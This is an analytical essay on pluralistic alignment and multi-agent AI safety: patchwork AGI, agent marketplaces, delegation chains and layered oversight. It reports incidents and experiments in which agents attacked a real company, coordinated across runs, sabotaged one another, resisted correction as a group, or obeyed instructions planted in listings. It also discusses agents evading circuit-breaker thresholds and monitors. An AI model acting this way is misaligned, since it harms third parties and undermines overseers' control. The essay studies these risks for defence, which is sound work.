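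This proposal is more cautious than "one set of values" suggests. The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it leaves options open where they diverge or are too hard to predict. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled preference held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than causing it. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt has to "fail visibly and safely".

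Yudkowsky has since repeated the point. In a remark quoted in Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explained that "coherent" specifies which parts of a volition the AI should act on and is not a prediction that the whole will be coherent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the proposal is only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

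So the proposal needs only enough agreement for the AI to do something useful, not the full Axiom of Rational Convergence. It also needs people's idealised wishes to carry more authority than their actual ones. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the proposal's built-in caution and object mainly to this second requirement. They worry that the views of anyone who doesn't fit the chosen model of rationality will be dismissed as errors.

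The authors also posted the quilt paper (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, and this dispute came up in the comments. One commenter objected that coherent extrapolated volition acts where human values already agree and doesn't impose agreement on anyone. An author replied that whoever builds the system will judge what counts as agreement from inside their own culture, and that to people in another culture the result will look exactly like imposition. When another commenter suggested aiming for outcomes that people would be happy with in hindsight, an author answered that people can't coordinate around something they will know only afterwards. The commenter had meant to use this test only to choose between two plans that are about equally easy to agree on.

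The reply about builders is good, but it also applies to the quilt. Under the four principles, a company still writes the base model's safety rules, and its staff also belong to a particular culture. The difference is that polycentric governance gives other people a way to contest those rules later. That is a considerable advantage over trusting one calculation, although Yudkowsky's design allows the AI to revise the procedure if people's extrapolated wishes require it.

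This debate may also cover only part of alignment. Yudkowsky himself thought choosing the goal was easier than building an AI that reliably keeps any goal without wiping out humanity. If that technical problem remains unsolved, an AI that ignores humanity's extrapolated wishes will ignore community norms too.

### Peace, facts and power

Leibo and colleagues' picture of society as a quilt seems to need at least one value that everybody shares, that living together peacefully is worth the compromises. A person who puts God's law or a revolution above peace doesn't share that value. Leibo and colleagues answer that coexistence doesn't require everyone's approval. People also obey rules because they think the procedure was fair, because obedience is in their interest, because the state forces them to, or out of habit. Their example of force is the US government's enforcement of school desegregation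 after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools.

This explains how coexistence can survive people who reject it, but not why AI designers should aim for coexistence. In the desegregation example, segregation was a local norm, and leaving it alone might have caused less conflict, but supporters of enforcement thought equality mattered more than local custom. One LessWrong commenter similarly worried that some practices are atrocities that call for opposition rather than compromise, even where a community considers them essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues reply to the general charge of relativism by calling their view pragmatism. They treat the condemnation of war crimes, for instance, as a principle that particular political systems defend because it protects pluralism. That still makes protecting pluralism a value, though a less demanding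 one than those in most moral theories.

Their treatment of facts is harder to defend. They reject the distinction between fact and opinion "in important ways", arguing that what counts as evidence depends on a community's norms. Some communities trust experiments, while others trust scripture or their elders. Yet Osindero and his co-authors also separate disputes that better information could resolve from disputes between incompatible worldviews, which sounds like the same distinction.

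The two positions can be reconciled if people find out which disputes they can resolve by trying to resolve them. Leibo and colleagues refuse to assume that people will agree on any particular kind of question, but they can still observe that people do agree on some. For example, two people who disagree about whether a shop is open can walk over and look, because both accept looking as a way to settle it.

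However, the evidence they offer for going further counts against their argument. They cite research showing that people in traditional societies rely on inherited techniques without understanding why the techniques work, but this presupposes that there is a fact about whether they work. This matters for AI because a medical chatbot may serve a community that distrusts vaccines. Leibo and colleagues want AI to translate between "legitimate" ways of reasoning, and a developer would need some standard of accuracy to decide which ones are legitimate.

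The third difficulty is power. Staring at a noisy passenger works because the passenger cares, or because the other passengers could do something worse. An AI system that could manipulate its critics or do without them might have no reason to care. Leibo and colleagues allow that feedback can be undermined, so they propose decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, and institutions that stop any one AI, company or coalition from gaining overwhelming power. They expect some agents to seek power whatever developers do, so they put more weight on limiting what those agents can achieve than on removing the motive.

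This is a sensible aim, and it is how constitutions deal with ambitious politicians. But they don't describe a feedback mechanism with the property they want. The approach also works only while power remains spread out. If one system becomes far more powerful than everything else, nobody will be able to sanction it. How likely that is depends partly on where general intelligence appears first.

### Patchwork AGI

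Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that it will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), whose five authors include Osindero, argues that it might instead arrive as a group of agents. In this "patchwork AGI", each agent falls short of general intelligence, but the group has it because the agents pass every task to whichever of them can do it best.

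Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a financial analysis that none of the agents could produce alone. Similarly, no employee of a company needs to know how to do everything.

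Such groups are expected mainly for economic reasons. Using the most capable model for a simple job is expensive, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce many specialized agents and software that directs work to them. Common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. A better coordinating program could then quite suddenly make a loose network far more capable, and people might not notice at first. The network could even include humans doing narrow jobs for agents that set the goals.

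The idea has a clear ancestor. In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which superintelligent abilities come from coordinating many limited services rather than from one agent. Tomašev and colleagues credit him and describe their own contribution as working out the consequences for safety. They suggest watching for several signs that a patchwork AGI has emerged:

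- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general intelligence.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can handle become more complex.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a faster rate.
- Stable clusters of agents form that exchange large amounts of information, which might act as "intelligence cores".

These would be difficult to use. To show that no member could do a task alone, someone has to test every member, and test again whenever a model improves. A dense cluster might also just be a popular payment service. Tomašev and colleagues accept that there may be no clear moment of arrival, so observers might have to follow trends instead of waiting for a threshold.

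The larger problem is that single models have improved so quickly. Tomašev and colleagues argue that individual agents are limited, citing 2025 work by Kwa and colleagues in which most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models can now handle much longer tasks. The financial report example is also out of date, since one ordinary agent can now search, read filings and run code.

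The case for specialists weakens if the best models become much cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a specialist may still cost slightly less even then. But the saving has to outweigh the trouble of finding the specialist, checking its work and fixing misunderstandings. Many customers won't bother to hire one when a single agent can do the whole job.

Still, better single models don't rule out groups. Developers now train models to work under a coordinating agent, so the most capable "single" product may be a team. Such a team differs from an open market of unrelated agents because one company builds it and can test it as a whole. I suspect AGI is more likely to come from one developer's model, or a team of its copies, than from a spontaneous network. The safety argument would still hold in that case, because several general systems from different companies would also have to deal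 with one another.

### Can safe agents form an unsafe group?

That argument depends on whether testing agents one at a time can miss dangers that appear when they interact. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 review by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a case in which OpenAI's agents on a cybersecurity test communicated in ways OpenAI had not intended and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of an Anthropic model coordinated across different test runs. In an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers divided an espionage campaign among several agents so that each task looked harmless.

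The OpenAI case is less conclusive than it appears, because the agents may not have been safe to begin with. Anderson notes that they probably wouldn't have found one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual. The group may have worsened bad behaviour without causing it. The espionage case better shows how harmless-looking parts can add up to a harmful whole, but the harmful purpose came from people.

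Experiments provide more direct support. Anthropic put several agents to work on the same software and gave them slightly different goals, such as translating it into different programming languages. Each goal was harmless, but the agents often sabotaged one another. Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents which individually accept correction can resist it as a group. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model on its own. These results make a good case that testing agents individually is not enough, though they don't show how often such failures will happen in ordinary use.

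They provide less support for the idea that groups suddenly become more capable. In another Anthropic experiment, a coordinated group of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond.

Similarity between agents can also be a weakness. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work against one another. Anderson points out that copies are also likely to go wrong together in the same situation. This concern applies to the quilt too, because a thousand communities could each customise their own AI system and still share a fault in the base model.

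Funders have started to treat these as open research questions. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million for outside researchers, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. The announcement does not mention Osindero. The funding is for realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents behave, stress tests of the systems that handle agents' identities and reputations, and ways to oversee large populations of agents. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in such populations do not yet exist. Without them, nobody can reliably check for signs of a patchwork AGI.

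## How would a safe market of AI agents work?

People can set the rules of the market in which agents trade, and so influence the group without controlling each agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) asked what those rules should be. Osindero is the last of the paper's seven authors.

They call a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another a sandbox economy. It can be intentional, meaning that people designed it, or emergent, meaning that it grew up by itself as people adopted agents. Its permeability is how far events inside it can affect the human economy, and the reverse. This gives four combinations:

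| | Impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | A sealed market for experiments | A designed market with controlled links to the human economy |
| **Emergent** | Agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is difficult | Agents buy and sell throughout the ordinary economy |

Tomašev and colleagues concede that an emergent, permeable sandbox economy is just AI agents taking part in the existing economy. "Sandbox" is an odd name for this, but they use the word to draw attention to the alternatives.

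They expect the emergent, permeable kind by default, because companies are already adopting agents and shared technical standards let those agents deal with one another. Avoiding it would take a plan, because permeability depends on everyone's choices together, which makes it a collective action problem. If one bank stops its agents from trading with outsiders, it loses business, and a crash can still reach it through other banks that kept their links. Every bank might prefer a safer market, but none has a reason to go first.

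The 2010 "flash crash", a sudden, severe fall in US share prices, shows the danger. Researchers think automated trading programs set it off by reacting to one another faster than people could intervene. Those programs were much simpler than today's agents. In a permeable agent economy, a similar chain reaction could hurt ordinary businesses before anyone understood it.

Bargaining could speed up in the same way. Suppose two people's assistants are trying to book the same hotel room. One gives up the room in return for credits, which it later spends on something its user cares about more. Both users may gain, and the assistants can make thousands of such deals. But if more bargaining gets better terms, each user has a reason to pay for more of it. Tomašev and colleagues call this high-frequency negotiation and worry that it would mostly benefit people with the best agents. Their paper on patchwork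 AGI, *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggests a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, like the taxes some economists propose for financial trades.

### Equal budgets and unequal agents

One proposal for making such a market fair comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone starts with the same number of credits, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

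Suppose A and B have 100 credits each, and both value a saved credit at 1. A values good X at 70 and good Y at 30. B values X at 40 and Y at 60. Each wins their favourite good by bidding one credit more than it is worth to the other, so A buys X for 41 and B buys Y for 31.

| | Value of own bundle | Value of the other's bundle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 + 59 = 129 | 30 + 69 = 99 |
| B | 60 + 69 = 129 | 40 + 59 = 99 |
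| B, after paying 65 for Y | 60 + 35 = 95 | 40 + 59 = 99 |

At first, neither A nor B envies the other. But if B's agent is weaker and pays 65 for Y, B would rather have A's bundle. Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal budgets don't make up for differences in the agents' abilities. They also point out that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them.

The envy test can miss the problem too. If B's agent had paid 60, B's bundle would be worth 100 and B would envy nobody, even though the agent had paid 29 credits more than necessary. An auditor who checked only for envy would approve a market where weak agents regularly overpaid.

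It would help to change the auction rules so that bids are sealed and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. B's agent would then pay 30 for Y whether it bid 60 or 65. The best strategy for a single item would be to bid what the item is worth to the user, which takes no bargaining skill. But the agent still needs information about what its user wants, and many purchases involve haggling rather than auctions.

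*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a weak agent costs its user when agents haggle. The experiments used 50 products sampled from a set of 100 real electronics, vehicles and homes. Nine language models took turns as buyer and seller, with up to 30 rounds of bargaining. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

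Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect of unequal agents by comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing of a strong model with a weak one had completed. Buyers with a weaker agent paid up to about 2% more than in a match between two strong agents. Sellers with a weaker agent received 9.5% less on average, and 14.13% less in the worst case. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these figures probably reflect homes much more than cheaper products such as headphones.

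Some agents also made simpler mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases. Buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard, and some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent prove it can afford something without revealing its budget, but this would not help a user whose agent reveals it anyway.

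Most of these models are now old, and the stronger ones already broke their budgets less often. In a more recent test, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling for employees in the company's San Francisco office. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees each had a $100 budget, so they started with equal money, as in Dworkin's auction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that two of the four runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, while the other two randomly mixed it with the smaller Haiku 4.5. PYMNTS also reports that the model's capability affected how deals turned out in the mixed runs.

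Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of fairness, because they didn't know which model represented them and couldn't see what a stronger one would have got them.

### Do agents compare offers?

Competition rewards good and cheap products only if buyers compare them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 agents for invented restaurants or contractors. A customer might want empanadas and free parking. The customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged them, received proposals and paid for one. The score was the value of the order minus its price, and an order that missed any requirement had no value.

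When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total score. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut the customers' total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. First proposals won 60% to 100% of the time, while third proposals almost never won, so answering quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from cooking better. The operator could collect all the proposals and deliver them together in random order, which would remove the advantage of speed but not make the agents better at comparing proposals.

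Bansal and colleagues studied a market in which nobody learned from earlier trades. In a real market, businesses would discover and exploit this habit, and developers would try to train it out of their agents.

### Markets with a mission

Besides auctions, which serve whatever their users want, Tomašev and colleagues consider markets that serve a shared goal, such as reducing plastic pollution. They borrow the idea from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should set ambitious missions and shape markets to achieve them. In the AI version, agents would earn a special currency for contributing to the mission. Smart contracts, programs that release a payment when agreed conditions are met, would enforce the terms.

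Tomašev and colleagues discuss five objections to mission-oriented policy from work by Kirchherr and colleagues. The objections are that missions oversimplify contested problems, rely too much on top-down control, involve too narrow a set of groups, favour chosen winners and have unintended consequences, as when an environmental goal holds back growth in poorer countries.

Tomašev and colleagues think agents may be easier to coordinate than people because they are more predictable and easier to steer. Even if that is true, most of the critics' objections remain, because they are about who chooses the goal and how. Agents that pursued a badly chosen goal more efficiently would do more damage.

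### Identity and oversight

None of these markets works if a cheat can simply come back under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues propose several kinds of proof:

- **Decentralised identifiers** are lasting names for agents that need no central authority. Each comes with cryptographic keys, so an agent can sign its messages and others can check the signature.
- **Verifiable credentials** are signed statements about an agent, like digital licences. A marketplace might certify that a seller has completed 500 sales, and any buyer who trusts the marketplace can rely on that.
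- **Proof of personhood** shows that a unique human being stands behind an account. Without it, one person could open a thousand accounts and collect a thousand of the equal budgets in Dworkin's auction. Worldcoin checks uniqueness by scanning people's irises, and BrightID by looking at their connections to people it has already verified.

The two market papers differ on how private an agent owner's identity should be. *Virtual Agent Economies* favours identifiers that owners control, with credentials that can hide who they are. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues want a central directory that ties every agent to the verified legal identity of its owner. The first approach protects people from tracking, while the second makes it easier to find whoever is responsible for harm. A directory that revealed owners only to investigators might achieve both, but whoever ran it would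 have a lot of power. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that companies, governments or even the agents might capture such central infrastructure.

Oversight would also start with machines, because agents trade too quickly for people to follow. In the 2025 proposal, automated monitors enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity. Other automated systems can then freeze an account while they gather evidence, and human experts handle only the most complex, novel or serious cases. A fraud the monitors miss would never reach a person, but sending experts a random sample of unflagged trades would help.

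### Four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* places the market within a wider plan, since Tomašev and colleagues think that no single measure will be enough. The plan has four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour expensive or impossible | Automatic pauses in trading |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Overseers can stop an agent and any work it has passed to others |
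| Monitoring and oversight | Catch problems that nobody predicted | Testers keep attacking the market to find weaknesses |
| Regulation | Hold people and companies responsible | Insurers charge more for riskier agents |

The automatic pauses are circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges. A sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of computing power, would trigger them. The response could range from slowing a few agents to pausing all but essential activity. Agents could evade fixed thresholds by staying just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues want some triggers to be secret and to change over time.

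Forfeitable stakes work like a deposit. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent puts money into an account that neither side controls. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to the injured party or an insurance pool.

The third example is a fee for redundant data. When an agent fills a shared database with material it already contains, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The market could charge by similarity, so an entry 95% redundant with existing ones would cost a lot and a new, verifiable one would cost very little. But two independent reports of the same fact are more reliable than one, and this fee would discourage the second. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each use would need its own measure of value.

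They argue that the layers would be robust if their failures were "largely uncorrelated". Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all four layers miss an attack with probability $0.1^4$, or one time in 10,000. But if 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all the layers share, at least one attack in 100 gets through, about a hundred times as many.

The AI monitors and judges are likely to share the agents' weaknesses, because they could all be copies of the same base model. A hidden instruction that fooled an agent might then also fool the monitor watching it and the judge deciding whether it loses its stake. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list this kind of "cognitive monoculture" among the threats to agent markets, and they include the case where different models have had the same safety training.

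The Microsoft experiment suggests that using models from several companies would solve only part of the problem. When businesses planted instructions in their descriptions, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted. A different model would have caught that attack. But every model tested favoured first proposals, so a second model would probably have made the same mistake.

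Testers could measure the overlap by trying the same attacks on every layer and counting how often the layers fail together. The most independent protections are probably those that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as spending limits, cryptographic signatures and courts. But courts act only after the harm, and they need reliable records of what happened.

### Insulation or usefulness

Tomašev and colleagues want to separate the agent market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. But an AI travel agent is useless if it can't book a real hotel, and every channel that lets agents do something valuable also lets harm out. They call this the leakage problem. As a compromise, they propose a permeable sandbox in which every channel is known and monitored, and people approve actions such as payments before they affect the real world. A separate currency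 for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could add some insulation.

Human approval would require many reviewers at this scale. If agents made a million transactions a day and only 1% needed approval, at two minutes each, the work would occupy more than 40 people full-time. Tomašev and colleagues admit that approval may become impracticable, and that a very capable system might manipulate the reviewers. Frequent requests also cause what the delegation paper calls alarm fatigue, where people start approving things without looking.

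The delegation paper proposes matching the checks to the task. Drafting an email is easy to undo, so an agent can do it freely, while sending one or deleting a database needs stricter control. This would save reviewers a lot of work, but it would not stop an attack like the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, where each step looked harmless.

### When agents hire other agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* looks more closely at a single transaction, in which one agent gives part of its work to another. Suppose a user asks agent A to launch a product in Spain. A hires agent B to build the website, and B hires agent C to translate it. Tomašev and colleagues want A to keep dividing the job until it can check every part. Agents then bid for the parts, and each contract sets the price, checks and penalties in advance.

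Each agent in the chain gives the next one fewer permissions than it has itself. B may be able to edit the whole website, but it gives C access only to the text. When C finishes, B checks the translation and signs a report. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly. If C has mistranslated a safety warning, A holds B responsible, and B can claim against C.

In a long chain of agents, the user may not know which agent did what. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. Accepting responsibility protects the user only to the extent that the agent's deposit, its insurance or its legal owner can pay the damages.

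The paper notes that when work is divided into parts that are easy to check, smaller parts make it harder for the agent doing each one to recognise a harmful purpose. Every task in a market could therefore be verified correctly while the combined work still helps someone commit a crime. Someone would have to review the whole plan as well as the parts, and it is not obvious who would do this in a chain of separate contracts.

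Careful checking takes time and computing power, so safety could become a "luxury good" that poorer users go without. Agents that skip checks could undercut those that don't. Tomašev and colleagues want rules that make some checks compulsory, for instance when agents handle payments or health data.

### Which proposals have people tried?

Some of the basic technology already exists, though it lacks many of the safeguards. The delegation paper reviews four widely used standards:

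| Standard | What it does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects AI models to tools and data | Built-in ways to limit an agent to part of a tool |
| A2A | Lets agents find one another and exchange tasks | Verification that a finished task was done properly |
| AP2 | Lets an agent spend money within a signed limit | A way to hold payment until someone has checked the work |
| UCP | Standardises shopping, from search to payment | Support for work that is not a purchase |

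Zhu et al. and Bansal et al. tested how agents behave in markets that had no deposits, credentials or circuit breakers. *Institutional AI* (2026) comes closer to testing the proposed remedies, and presents its approach as complementary to *Distributional AGI Safety*. It uses a simulated Cournot market, where companies choose how much to produce and can push up prices by all producing less. A program enforces public rules against such collusion while the agents trade, and the researchers measure how their behaviour changes.

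Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. In 2025 they recommended supervised pilots with narrow goals, such as managing a university campus's energy use, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. Researchers could first simulate such a pilot in Concordia, whose game master can already keep track of money. A more revealing test would be to give some agents weaker models and see whether their users still got a fair share of the water.
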